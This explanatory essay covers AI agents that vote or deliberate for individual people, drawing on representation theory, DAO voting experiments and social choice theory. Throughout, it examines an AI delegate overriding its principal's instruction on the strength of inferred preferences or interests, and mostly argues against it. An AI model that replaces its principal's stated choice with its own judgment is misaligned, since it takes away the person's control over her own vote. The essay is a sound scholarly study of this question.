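# How AI Delegates Should Weigh What People Say Against What They Infer

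## What an AI delegate is, and what it can follow

An AI delegate is an AI agent that votes, negotiates or deliberates on behalf of one person. That person is the principal, the usual word in law and economics for someone who authorises another to act for them. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) applies the word to AI agents of every sort. The human remains the principal while software exercises the delegated authority, and it can be unclear exactly what the human authorised.

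That uncertainty matters more in a collective decision, where several people's choices combine into one outcome that binds them all. If a shopping agent misreads its owner and buys the wrong shoes, the owner can return them, but an agent that misreads its principal in a vote can help pass or defeat a measure that affects everyone else.

In political theory, "delegate" has a narrower sense. The delegate model, or mandate view, holds that representatives should do what the people they represent have said. The trustee view, which Edmund Burke defended, holds that they should use their own judgment of what serves those people. An AI delegate may follow either view, because "delegate" here means only that the agent acts for someone.

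### Proxy voting and liquid democracy

Proxy voting is the closest older arrangement. A member of a voting body who cannot or does not want to attend authorises someone else, the proxy, to vote for them. The proxy may have instructions for each motion or may be free to choose. The British House of Commons let members vote this way during the Covid-19 pandemic, and at one stage in 2021 one Conservative whip, Stuart Andrew, held a majority of the votes in the house. He followed each member's instructions, so he did not always cast all the votes the same way. Shareholders use proxies routinely, and proxies cast about a tenth of all votes in the 2026 Dutch municipal elections. A proxy can also replace the principal's will with their own, as in some Chinese villages, where one person often votes for a whole family even when the others are present.

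Liquid democracy makes votes transferable. Each person may vote directly or hand their vote to someone else, who may pass it on. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. Ana can take her vote back at any time, and she can pick one delegate for budgets and another for planning. She chooses a person rather than a position, so Carla's judgment decides how Ana's vote is cast. The German Pirate Party used liquid democracy software for its internal decisions. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, by Droll, Kaushik and Messias, traces vote delegation in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) to liquid democracy. DAOs are online bodies whose members hold tokens and use them to vote on spending and rules. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) describes how holders of the Cardano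 blockchain's currency can assign their voting power to representatives who vote on governance. Delegation of this sort is a response to limited attention. Droll and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 1 percent of users voted frequently.

### Instruction, inferred preference and inferred interest

An AI delegate can follow three kinds of guidance. An instruction, also called a stated preference, is what the principal has told the delegate to do or value. An inferred preference is the delegate's prediction of what the principal would choose, based on past choices, interviews or a profile. An inferred interest is the delegate's judgment of what would be good for the principal, whether or not they would choose it.

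Suppose a member of a housing cooperative tells her agent to vote against any rise in the monthly charges. Some months later, the board proposes a rise of 15 euros a month for three years, or 540 euros per household, to repair the roof. If the roof fails before it is repaired, each household will owe about 4,000 euros. The member has usually voted for maintenance at past meetings, but she has told the agent nothing about the roof.

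An agent that follows the instruction votes no. "Any rise" covers a small one, and she made no exception for repairs. Her instruction is also more recent than her votes, and she may have had a reason for it that the agent cannot see, such as a lost job.

An agent that follows the preference it infers probably votes yes. It treats the instruction as one piece of evidence beside her record on maintenance, and predicts that she would accept the rise if she saw this proposal. The prediction could easily be wrong. The cooperative may have paid for the earlier repairs out of its reserves, in which case she has never voted to pay more herself.

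An agent that follows the inferred interest also votes yes, but it decides by comparing costs. If the repair removes the danger, 540 euros is worth paying whenever the chance of a 4,000-euro failure is above 13.5 percent, and for an old roof it may well be. The agent ignores her voting record but considers her circumstances, because a household that cannot afford another 15 euros a month may be worse off with the rise however likely the failure is.

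The last two agents both go beyond her words and vote yes, but they make different claims. One predicts that she would choose the repair, and the other claims that the repair is good for her. People often frame the choice as one of stated against inferred preferences, which obscures this difference. She can refute the prediction by looking at the proposal and voting no. Researchers test such predictions by the match rate, the share of decisions on which the agent chooses what the principal chose. The claim that the repair is good for her could still be true if she voted no, because people sometimes vote against their own interests. For the same reason, a high match rate is no evidence for that claim.

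Small changes to the story make her inferred preference differ from her inferred interest. If she had opposed every past repair, the agent would infer that she opposes the rise, as her instruction says, but it would still infer that the rise is in her interest. If she were moving out next spring but had always backed repairs out of loyalty to the building, she would probably support the rise against her financial interest. So evidence that agents predict people well doesn't justify letting them overrule people for their own good. That would require separate evidence that agents judge welfare well.

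For some principals, a delegate has little to follow except inferred interests. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, suggests that AI proxies could speak for children, animals and future generations in the legislative process. Children can say something about what they want, but animals cannot instruct an agent, and people not yet born have no past choices to extrapolate from.

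The cooperative member, by contrast, is available to be asked. The proxy that AI Frontiers describes votes without consulting its owner when past behaviour makes the owner's position clear, and asks clarifying questions when it does not. It can also guess an answer, check the guess with its owner, and use its wrong guesses to set how often it should consult. Asking takes up attention that the member delegated to save, and it fails if she does not reply before the vote closes. The wording matters too, because she may well give different answers to "Do you accept a higher charge?" and "Should we fix the roof before it fails?" on the same day.

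Or the agent can abstain, which avoids attributing to her a view she may not hold. An abstention isn't counted if the motion needs a majority of the votes cast, but it has the same effect as a vote against the roof if the motion needs a majority of all members.

### The model default

A language model asked to vote on behalf of a principal it has no information about will usually still take a position. This position, the model default, comes from the model's training. In the cooperative, the default might be that prudent people repair roofs.

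The default matters most when the agent knows little about the principal. Years of the member's votes and messages can move the agent away from the default, but if it has only a two-line profile, much of its answer will come from the model, even if it writes a rationale that mentions her values. The agent may fall back on the default with any of the three guides, whether it is interpreting a vague instruction ("be sensible about money"), predicting her choice, or deciding what would be good for her.

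An agent can also match its principal's view by default, without knowing it. Suppose that 80 of 100 members favour the repair and that every member's agent, running on the same model, votes yes by default. The match rate is 80 percent, although no agent has learned anything about its member, and all 20 opponents have their votes cast for a repair they oppose. If only 45 members had favoured the repair, the same default would have reversed the result. A hundred human proxies would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, but agents that share a model can all make the same mistake. AI Frontiers raises the political version of this worry, that a proxy might lean towards the views of the corporation that built it.

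### From digital twins to personal agents

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed what he called augmented democracy in 2018. His *Augmented Democracy* dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January of that year, and MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy* places his public talk at TED2018. He started from the view that direct democracy is limited by people's attention, not by communication technology. In one round, Madrid let residents decide on about 30 million euros of public investment, but few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes.

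Hidalgo's remedy was a digital twin, personalised software that would predict how its user would vote on each bill before the legislature. Users would answer surveys, correct wrong predictions and, if they wished, share reading or purchasing data. They would choose the algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. He compared the design to a dial. At one end, every twin would copy the vote of its user's elected representative, as in the present system. Turning the dial would pass more decisions to the twins. In the vocabulary above, his twins would follow inferred preferences. He wanted experiments with the twins to be unofficial and non-binding, and he thought the software of the time was far from good enough.

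Language models changed that last judgment. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained six of them on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The models predicted unseen choices more accurately than a rule that assumed everyone backs whatever their own side proposes. That is a low standard for an agent that will cast someone's vote, but meeting it means the models learned something about people beyond their party. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, has since extended the work to twins of political parties and to attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. He presents the results as building blocks rather than a complete system.

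Others want the agent to cast the vote. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from a user's past actions and vote for them in DAOs. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts his diagnosis of low turnout and concentrated power, but argues that the vote should go back to the human, with cryptography to protect it. By September 2026, when Komaitis and Chowdhury were writing, Meta had launched Muse, an autonomous personal agent, and software that acts for one person had become a consumer product.

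### Binding votes so far

AI agents already cast binding votes, chiefly in DAOs. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents on the UOMI Network vote for token holders under rules fixed in advance on the blockchain, so they act almost entirely on instruction. In a much-cited experiment, *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voter and ran it on more than 3,000 past proposals. Its votes were not binding, and it reached its own position on each proposal rather than acting for a principal.

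The fullest record comes from Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. In September 2024 its DAO lent the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year to a pool run by a group called Event Horizon, to give small holders a reason to take part. For six months only 10 to 15 people voted on a typical proposal. The group then gave users AI agents, and Event Horizon's *The mission* reports that the number of voters rose to 150 in two weeks. Users set up an agent by answering a few questions, which took under two minutes, and they could preview its vote and step in. Event Horizon compared the user to an emperor who states broad wishes and the agent to a consul who pursues them until told otherwise.

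Each agent therefore started from a short instruction about values and inferred the votes from it. Having only two minutes of information per person left plenty of room for the model's defaults to influence the votes. Event Horizon asked whether 10 people voting by hand were better than 10,000 agents that matched their humans 90 percent of the time, but the 90 percent was hypothetical. The agents split on one grant programme, where Event Horizon counted 79 votes for and 17 against, and the pool voted in favour. Event Horizon attributed a handful of the votes against to "forced votes" that followed an outside instruction, so the tally mixed inferred and instructed votes.

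By May 2025 the pool was the DAO's 19th-largest delegate. L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked members to formally approve the change to agents and gave them the option of cutting the pool to 100,000 tokens. Many members complained that they had lent the votes to bring in people and that nobody had asked them about software. This was the cooperative member's problem on a larger scale, since the DAO had given an instruction and Event Horizon had departed from it because it believed agents served the same purpose better. One delegate, SEEDGov, pointed out in the proposal's thread that the pool now had 187 active agents, when only 18 individuals had voted in December, and wondered who controlled them. Event Horizon had already offered to make the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote.

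The cut won, and a later post in the thread records the start of the transfer returning 6.9 million tokens to the treasury. The pool itself had backed the cut, by 189 votes to 25 for no change. It kept voting with its smaller share, and Goverland's *AGV - 2026 Council Elections* (2025) shows about 385 votes in a ballot that closed on 3 December 2025.

These electorates are small enough for a block of agents to matter. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that no current DAO caps the share of voting power that AI agents may hold, and cites an analysis of two large DAOs in which three to five voters could decide most votes. DAOs may not remain the main testing ground, since Fortune (2026) reports that investors and founders have soured on them.

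Shareholder voting is becoming automatic by simpler means than AI delegates. American companies may now enrol small shareholders in programmes that follow a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board, without inferring what they want (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). JPMorgan's Proxy IQ does use AI, but it serves the bank's fund managers rather than individual investors. For public elections, AI Frontiers expects AI proxies to advise voters first, and considers an AI that casts the ballot itself far more speculative.

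## Arguments about obeying and judging in political representation

The housing cooperative member's agent has to choose between following what she said and using its own judgment. Elected representatives have long faced much the same choice. The classic arguments on each side are about people who sit in assemblies, debate with one another and answer to voters. Some of those arguments depend on these facts, so they fail for software that serves one person.

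### Burke's speech at Bristol

The best-known statement of the trustee view is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He gave it on 3 November 1774, after the sheriffs had declared him and Henry Cruger the city's two members of Parliament. Cruger had just told the voters that he would obey their instructions, and Burke told them that he would not do the same.

Edmund Burke argued that a representative should stay in close contact with his voters, give their wishes great weight and always put their interests ahead of his own. But Burke said he also owes them his own judgment, and betrays them if he gives it up to follow their opinion.

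Burke had two main reasons for opposing binding instructions from voters. He argued that law-making is a matter of reasoning, and that such instructions fix the vote before the reasoning has begun and leave the decision to people who may be 300 miles from the debate. He also argued that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a meeting of ambassadors each defending a local interest against the rest. If Bristol wanted something plainly harmful to the country, Bristol's member should oppose it like any other member.

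In his argument about reasoning, Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail over his. So his argument doesn't support an agent that overrules its principal on a matter of taste. If the cooperative is voting on whether to paint the stairwell green or grey, and the member has said grey, the agent has nothing to reason about.

Burke also used "interest" in an unusual sense. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke thought of interests as broad, fixed and mostly economic, such as the trading interest or the agricultural interest. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, yet Burke held that Bristol's members represented it because both cities shared the trading interest. He almost never wrote about the interest of an individual, so a politician could know the trading interest without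 knowing any particular merchant. An agent deciding whether one household can afford another 15 euros a month needs the personal facts that Burke could ignore.

Burke lost his seat in Bristol because he had gone against the city's wishes on several issues. By 1780 he plainly could not win there, so he withdrew from the poll. His patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat elsewhere, and he stayed in Parliament until 1794.

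### Imperative mandates and pledged electors

One source for the mandate view is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), which held that nobody can represent another's will, that the people's deputies are only their agents, and that a law the people have not ratified in person is not a law. Karl Marx praised the Paris Commune of 1871 for its imperative mandate, under which delegates had to follow formal instructions and voters could recall them at any time. Defenders of this arrangement argue that voters send a representative to do something they could have done themselves, so the voters' purpose is the one that counts. They also ask why each district elects its own member if every member is supposed to serve the whole country.

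Most democracies have sided with Burke, and many forbid imperative mandates. Deputies came to Versailles in 1789 with instructions from their districts, but the National Assembly they formed disregarded those instructions. The French constitution of 1791 then declared that deputies represented the whole nation and that nobody could give them a mandate. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sets out the modern European position in its *Report on the Imperative Mandate and Similar Practices* (2009). Like Burke, whom it cites, the commission holds that even members elected locally represent the nation as well as their own voters, and that the nation has a will of its own.

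Where imperative mandates survive, representatives may take their orders from a party. The Council of Europe notes that some countries have used these mandates to stop members from changing sides after an election. Serbia's 2006 constitution lets deputies irrevocably place their seats at the disposal of the party that nominated them. The *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework*, from the Venice Commission and ODIHR (the election and human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), urges Serbia to revoke this provision. Deputies under such a rule obey their party rather than their voters, and an AI delegate would have the same fault if its developer's instructions ranked above its user's.

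American presidential electors are a clearer case of obedience to voters. Each state appoints electors, who formally vote for the president. Alexander Hamilton expected electors to use their own judgment, but parties soon began nominating people who pledged to support the party's candidate. In 2016, three electors in Washington State broke their pledge to Hillary Clinton and voted for Colin Powell, hoping that electors pledged to Donald Trump would break theirs too. The state fined each of them $1,000, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fines in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020).

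An elector has far less to judge than a member of Parliament. The elector votes on one question, which the voters have just answered, with no debate or amendment in between. An AI delegate that votes yes or no on a published motion is in much the same position if its instruction is about that motion. The cooperative member's instruction was not, because she gave it months before the board proposed the repair. Even for electors, the court left open whether a state could make them vote for a candidate who had died. Horace Greeley died in 1872 between election day and the electors' vote. Most of his electors chose someone else, and Congress refused to count the votes of the three who still voted for him.

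### Pitkin's answer and Rehfeld's three questions

Pitkin thought each side was right about part of what representation means. Someone who only carries out orders is a tool, and someone who ignores the wishes of the people he acts for isn't representing them, however much good he does them. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes, she concludes that a representative must act in the principal's interest, but in a way that the principal does not object to. The principal's wishes need not direct every decision, but they must be "potentially there and potentially relevant".

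She expected people's wishes and interests to agree most of the time, because people generally want what is good for them. When the two conflict, the representative may depart from people's wishes but owes them a reason based on their own interests. A representative who is persistently at odds with their wishes and has no such reason has stopped representing them.

Pitkin also rejected imitation as a standard. Suppose Jones sends a representative to a financial conference because he is bad with figures. Jones himself would despair at the numbers and probably decide badly, so an agent that copied him perfectly would be useless to him. But this example depends on Jones lacking the skill to decide. The cooperative member lacks the time, and nothing suggests that she would judge the repair badly if she read the board's letter. An agent that overrode her likely judgment for the same reason would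 be assuming an incompetence that she never admitted to.

Under Pitkin's rule, the agent could vote for the roof repair if it told the member that the repair would cost her 540 euros and a failure about 4,000. "Prudent owners repair roofs" would not be enough, because that reason is not about her in particular. The rule doesn't specify when the agent must give its reason. Politicians mostly explain their votes afterwards, but a software agent can send its reason before voting and the member can reply, so its duty to explain often becomes a duty to ask her first.

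The political scientist Jane Mansbridge separates two senses of accountability: punishing representatives for wrongdoing, and having them give an account of what they did. Where possible, she favours choosing a representative who already wants what the principal wants. The two would then question each other to see whether they still agree. This approach suits software better than punishment does, but a language model can write a persuasive reason for voting either way, and that reason may have had little to do with how it reached its decision. The principal would learn more from a list of the facts the agent relied on and the instructions it set aside.

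Rehfeld, in *Representation Rethought* (2009), argues that the dispute conflates three questions: whether representatives seek the good of all or of a part, whether they rely on their own judgment or someone else's, and how responsive they are to sanctions, such as losing the next election. Two answers to each question give eight types of representative, where the old debate recognised only delegates and trustees. Burke sought the good of the whole, used his own judgment and was not very responsive to the threat of defeat. Another member might also use her own judgment but seek only the good of Bristol. A third might seek the good of the country but let the voters decide what that was.

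Separating the questions shows that Burke's point about debate concerns whose judgment should decide, while his point about the nation concerns whose good to seek. A developer could accept the first for an AI delegate and reject the second, building an agent that uses its own judgment about what serves the member but never trades her interests against her neighbours'. If the developer doesn't make this choice and only tells the agent to "use good judgment", a model that favours whatever seems best for the building by default may start working for the building instead of the member. Rehfeld holds that his questions apply to any decision maker, elected or not, so they can be asked about software too.

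### Which of Burke's reasons apply to software

Advocates of AI political proxies have a different view of what representatives are for. AI Frontiers argues that representation exists mostly because citizens cannot all fit in the chamber and have no time to follow every issue. Elections reveal very little about what voters want. A voter picks one candidate based on a few prominent issues, and the winner has to guess what the voter thinks about the others. Ballot measures are more specific but allow only a yes or a no, so a popular idea can fail because of slightly wrong wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again.

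Proxies could remove these limits. They could answer hundreds of questions on a ballot, vote more often, and choose among many versions of a proposal. In the most extreme version, AI Frontiers describes a possible legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. People in a permanent local minority would have their own representative, and those who now vote less, often because they are poorer, would count equally if everyone had equal access to a proxy. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a similar system, in which each citizen's agent reads every bill and votes according to the citizen's opinions, ethical intuitions and views on how to distribute resources.

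If representation exists only because there are too many people to meet in one place, Burke's argument for independent judgment loses its basis. His argument also depended on three features of Parliament, and an agent with one principal may have none of them.

Burke objected that binding instructions settle a question before representatives have debated it. If AI agents only vote on a fixed motion, there is no debate to pre-empt, although an agent may still learn something after it receives its instruction. If the agents do deliberate, Burke's objection has some force, because a rigidly instructed agent cannot respond to a good argument. But he also complained of a system "in which one set of men deliberate, and another decide", and deliberating agents come close to recreating it, since they hear the arguments while the people who must live with the result do not. Distance no longer prevents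 those people from hearing the arguments, because an agent can send its principal a new one within seconds, but she lacks the time to read it.

Burke also relied on a national interest that outranked Bristol's. In the cooperative, the member herself is in the position of a member of Parliament. She holds the vote and can decide what any duty she has to consider her neighbours requires. Her agent is more like someone Burke might have sent to vote in his place. The bans on imperative mandates protect the judgment of the person who holds the seat, so if any lesson from them applies here, it is that her agent should not override her judgment.

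Voters could also remove a representative at an election, as Bristol in effect did with Burke. A user can delete an agent, but the software has no career to lose, so the threat of deletion gives it no incentive to behave better beforehand. Its developer could lose customers, though perhaps not over one vote about a roof. Deletion also comes too late to change the vote that prompted it, and the user must first notice what the agent did. Burke's career suggests that the sanction can be weak even for a person, since he lost his voters but kept his place in Parliament.

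AI Frontiers raises a harder objection to its own proposal. People form political preferences through education, discussion and argument, so if proxies do the arguing, their owners may form fewer views for the proxies to represent. People might even adopt the AI's version of what they think. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman makes a related criticism of César Hidalgo's digital twins. They would skip the public debate that helps people tell their impulses and mistakes from what they value on reflection. This objection applies even to an agent that predicts its owner perfectly, because she would still lose chances to develop her views.

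### What people would want if they knew more

Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what people want. Lechterman points out that a person's online record, full of doom-scrolling and impulse purchases, may reflect her vices more than her values. Some preferences rest on ignorance or hatred. An obvious remedy is for the agent to predict what the person would choose if she were better informed. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests that AI proxies for small investors could eventually vote as those investors would if they had far more time, knowledge and resources to study each proposal.

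In AI research, this idea is most closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, a person wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. She decides to take box A because she guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense she wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this her volition. He extends the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He intended this as a goal for a very powerful AI that would serve all of humanity by acting where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He also saw that the extrapolation might be unpredictable or contradictory, or might end so far from a person's present views that it would be hard to explain to her.

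For a delegate, that last problem matters most. Suppose an engineer has found rot in the roof beams and the member hasn't heard. Predicting how she would vote if she knew is a small step beyond an ordinary inferred preference. But a prediction of how she would vote if she were wiser and less anxious about money is closer to an inferred interest, because the delegate has to decide how wisdom would change her vote.

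In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin described the paternalism in such claims. He thought it more dangerous to claim that people's "real" selves have already agreed, so that nobody has overruled them, than to overrule them for their own good and admit it. An agent claims this kind of agreement when it tells its owner "you would have wanted this." The agent's defenders can reply that people welcome corrections about facts, and that someone who wrongly guessed the diamond was in box A would thank a friend who handed her box B. That is a good reply when everyone knows that she wants the diamond. It is much weaker in the roof case, because the member may learn about the rot and still put her monthly budget first.

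The other objection is that nobody can check the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly criticizes Pitkin for relying on people's objective interests without adequately explaining how to identify them. Researchers could at least test small extrapolations by having agents predict how people will vote after a neutral briefing, then briefing those people and comparing their votes with the predictions. James Fishkin's deliberative polls already measure how the views of a random sample of citizens change after they study and discuss an issue. But someone has to choose what goes into the briefing, and no experiment can turn a member into the person she wishes she were. Simulations like those in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) can show how language models vote when they pursue people's long-term interests, but not whether those people would have come to agree with the votes.

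Often the agent has no need to extrapolate. If the vote is a week away, it can tell her about the beams.

### Predicting a vote and having the right to cast it

A husband who can predict his wife's vote almost perfectly after thirty years of marriage is still not allowed to fill in her ballot. The whip who held so many proxies in the House of Commons had the right to cast them because each member had authorised him, not because he was good at guessing their views. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys acknowledge the same worry about AI delegates, that learning a person's preferences does not give an agent that person's mandate.

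*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives several reasons why even a very accurate AI process should not replace voting. Political legitimacy rests on informed consent, which people cannot give to a process they cannot interpret. Citizens should have equal shares in controlling the state and be able to contest its decisions. They also need to hold someone to account, which requires an actor coherent enough to be predictable. Better predictions would not meet any of these demands. Lechterman adds that people might feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency, even good ones, though he admits that it is unclear how much weight this deserves and that many people might accept such alienation in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

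In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, but one person's support for the idea cannot authorise an agent to vote for another person. An agent also gains no authority when others treat it as speaking for someone. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative by treating them as one, even if nobody has authorised them. If the cooperative's board ran a simulation of each member and took the outputs as the members' opinions, the simulations would have this kind of influence but no authority.

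A natural reply is that a principal can authorise the prediction, just as people give lawyers and relatives discretion over serious matters. If the member tells her agent to vote as it thinks she would, its authority to vote comes from her permission, and the accuracy of its predictions affects how well it does the job. She could also tell it to do whatever is best for her, as Jones in effect told his representative. But the agent can act on her inferred interests only if she has authorised that too, because permission to predict her choice does not include permission to replace it with a better one.

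Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, think that authorisation also needs a right of correction. They object that people whom researchers simulate usually have no way to see, sanction or correct their stand-ins, and they built a public platform, Habermolt, to provide one. Each user's agent interviews the user, keeps a written memory of their views, contributes opinions to group discussions, and ranks the statements competing to become the group's shared position. The user can edit the memory, opinions and rankings at any time, or withdraw an opinion altogether, and the platform then recalculates the group's result. Every week it emails the user about the recent action by their agent that another model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

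This answers much of the objection, but discussions on Habermolt stay open until someone closes them, so a late correction still counts, which is not true of most votes. Once the cooperative has hired the roofers, the member can correct her agent only for next time. Before a binding vote is counted, she needs a chance to correct her agent and enough notice to use it. Users on Habermolt may also be unaware of most of the discussions their agents join, and Low and Duys found that getting people to come back and check was at least as hard as representing them faithfully. If people seldom use their right to correct their agents, its existence is only weak evidence that they agree with what their agents did.

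The member can also give permission only on her own behalf. Her neighbours must live with the result of the vote, and they may have agreed to be outvoted by one another but not by software. Members of the Arbitrum DAO made this complaint when votes they had lent to bring in people went to AI agents, and the consent of each agent's user did not resolve it. A cooperative that wants to avoid the same dispute would need to decide in its rules whether agents may vote, and on whose guidance, before any member's agent votes on the roof.

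## What social choice theory says about filling in missing votes

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. In its terms, an AI delegate with incomplete instructions has a ballot its principal only partly filled in. Suppose the cooperative's board offers three options for the roof: a full repair that raises the monthly charges, a cheap patch paid for from the reserves, and waiting a year. The member who told her agent to oppose any rise has ranked the full repair last. She has not said whether she prefers the patch to waiting, so her agent would have to guess that part of her ballot.

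### When the gaps do not matter

Whether a missing vote needs to be guessed depends on the other ballots. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) proposes considering every way of completing the incomplete ballots. An option is a necessary winner if it wins under all of these completions, and a possible winner if it wins under at least one. The proposal is meant for cases where some people have not voted yet, new options appear after people have voted, or voters leave some comparisons open.

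Suppose ten members each vote for their favourite option. Four choose the patch, three choose the full repair and one chooses waiting. The other two have told their agents only to oppose any rise, so each of them favours either the patch or waiting. Even if both would rather wait, the patch wins with four votes against three for each of the others. The patch is a necessary winner, so the two agents don't need to predict anything. If the two members had given no instruction at all, the full repair could have won with five votes.

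Suppose that three members choose the patch and four the full repair, and everything else stays the same. If both agents vote for the patch, it wins by five to four. If both vote to wait, the full repair wins, and if they split, the patch and the repair tie, so the gap decides the outcome. But waiting cannot win, and both agents' members ranked the full repair last, so a vote for the patch serves them whether they prefer the patch or waiting. An agent that knew the other ballots could work this out without predicting its member's favourite. It would be voting tactically, though, and the record would show its member supporting a patch she may not much like.

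Lang (2020), in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, gives a simple test for elections of this kind. An option is certain to win or tie once its lead over its nearest rival is at least as large as the number of votes still to come. On a yes-or-no motion, a lead larger than the number of unresolved ballots guarantees a win. The test assumes that the organiser knows how many people will vote.

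Other voting rules make the calculation harder. Under a scoring rule, each voter ranks the options and each rank earns a fixed number of points. Konczak and Lang thought a computer could quickly find both the necessary and the possible winners under any such rule. Later research, summarised in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020), showed that they were right about necessary winners. But finding possible winners is NP-complete for the standard family of scoring rules, apart from plurality (one vote for a favourite) and veto (one vote against the worst), so no known method is fast on every large case. A voting platform can skip guessing the missing votes if there is a necessary winner, so it needs only the fast calculation to check.

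The platform would have to run this test, because one member's agent cannot see everyone else's ballot. Publishing a running tally would let each agent run it, but would also encourage more tactical voting. The test also often gives no answer. Lang notes that when ballots have many gaps, almost every option is a possible winner. The platform could then calculate the share of completions in which each option wins, but it would have to decide how likely each completion is, which again requires inference.

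The same mathematics describes manipulation. Lang points out that if some voters have not voted yet, the possible winners are exactly the options those voters could elect by coordinating. So if one company's model fills in all the missing ballots, the company could get any of the possible winners elected.

A missing vote does not always conceal a preference. Konczak and Lang distinguish a voter whose preference is unknown to others from a voter who refuses to compare two options, and they consider their method better suited to the first case. If the member thinks that patching and waiting are both irresponsible and declines to rank them, her agent has no hidden ranking to discover.

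### Proxies for voters who know only some of the options

When a vote has hundreds of options, nearly every ballot is incomplete. Project Catalyst, which distributes the Cardano blockchain's treasury funds, routinely receives more than a thousand proposals in a round. In *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting*, Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) ask whether proxies can help such a vote elect the proposal that would have won if everyone had studied every proposal. In their model, each voter has studied only a few proposals, but would approve or reject any of the others if she studied it. Proxies publish complete ballots. A voter hands her vote to a proxy who agrees with enough of her opinions, and otherwise votes directly on the proposals she has studied. The proposal with the most approvals wins.

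Amanatidis and colleagues make very generous assumptions about proxies. Their proxies know every voter's full preferences, including those the voter hasn't worked out herself, have no interests of their own, and coordinate with one another. Anything impossible for these proxies is also impossible for real ones.

Even so, a single proxy can fail almost completely if voters delegate only to a proxy that matches more than half of their known opinions. Suppose everyone would approve a library if they read the proposal, but nobody has read it. The voters come in pairs, and each pair has studied only two proposals of its own, say a playground and a car park. One voter likes both, and the other likes only the playground. The proxy must match both of a voter's opinions to attract that voter, so it can attract at most one from each pair, and only by approving the playground. The other voter votes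 directly and also approves the playground, so the playground beats the library by one vote. With 1,000 voters, a proposal that two people support can therefore beat one that everyone would support if they read it.

If voters accept any proxy that agrees with at least half of their known opinions, two proxies are always enough to elect the best proposal. In the simplest case, everyone has studied the same proposals and the best one isn't among them. One proxy approves everything and the other approves only the best proposal. Every voter agrees with at least one of them on at least half of the proposals she has studied, so every vote goes to a proxy that approves the best proposal.

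This result is good for the group, but it can override individual ballots. A voter who has studied six proposals and dislikes three of them may find that her vote went to all six. An agent that served only her could keep her six answers and fill in the rest. The proof covers a similar case. If there are as many proxies as voters, and each proxy copies one voter's full preferences, the best proposal wins however much agreement the voters demand. The impossibility comes from making one published ballot serve many people. But the guarantee for personal agents also assumes that they know their principals perfectly, so the whole difficulty becomes predicting what each principal prefers.

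The model also shows that wide delegation doesn't guarantee a good result. In one example, two of three voters delegate to a proxy that approves everything, and the winner is a proposal that only one of them really supports, although all three would have approved another.

Amanatidis and colleagues tested the model on film ratings from the MovieLens database. They used each user's ratings to estimate what that user would think of similar, unseen films. Direct voting on incomplete ballots chose films close to the best. To make the choice harder, they added a film that nobody had reviewed and everyone would like. Proxies then helped, especially when users had few known opinions or demanded little agreement. Missing opinions therefore don't always spoil a vote, but they do when the options people haven't studied differ from the ones they have, as a new proposal may.

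### What delegation does to accuracy

Liquid democracy theory, by contrast, usually assumes that one of two options is correct, as when a country wants to choose whichever of two policies will make it richer. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right (the Condorcet jury theorem). Delegating to people who know more should then make the correct result even more likely.

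*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) shows that delegating votes to more competent people can make a group's decision worse. In its example, one well-known voter is right 80 percent of the time and the other 100 voters are each right two-thirds of the time. If all 101 vote directly, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the other 100 all delegate to the well-known voter, the group is right only 80 percent of the time, because its decision depends on one opinion instead of 101 separate ones.

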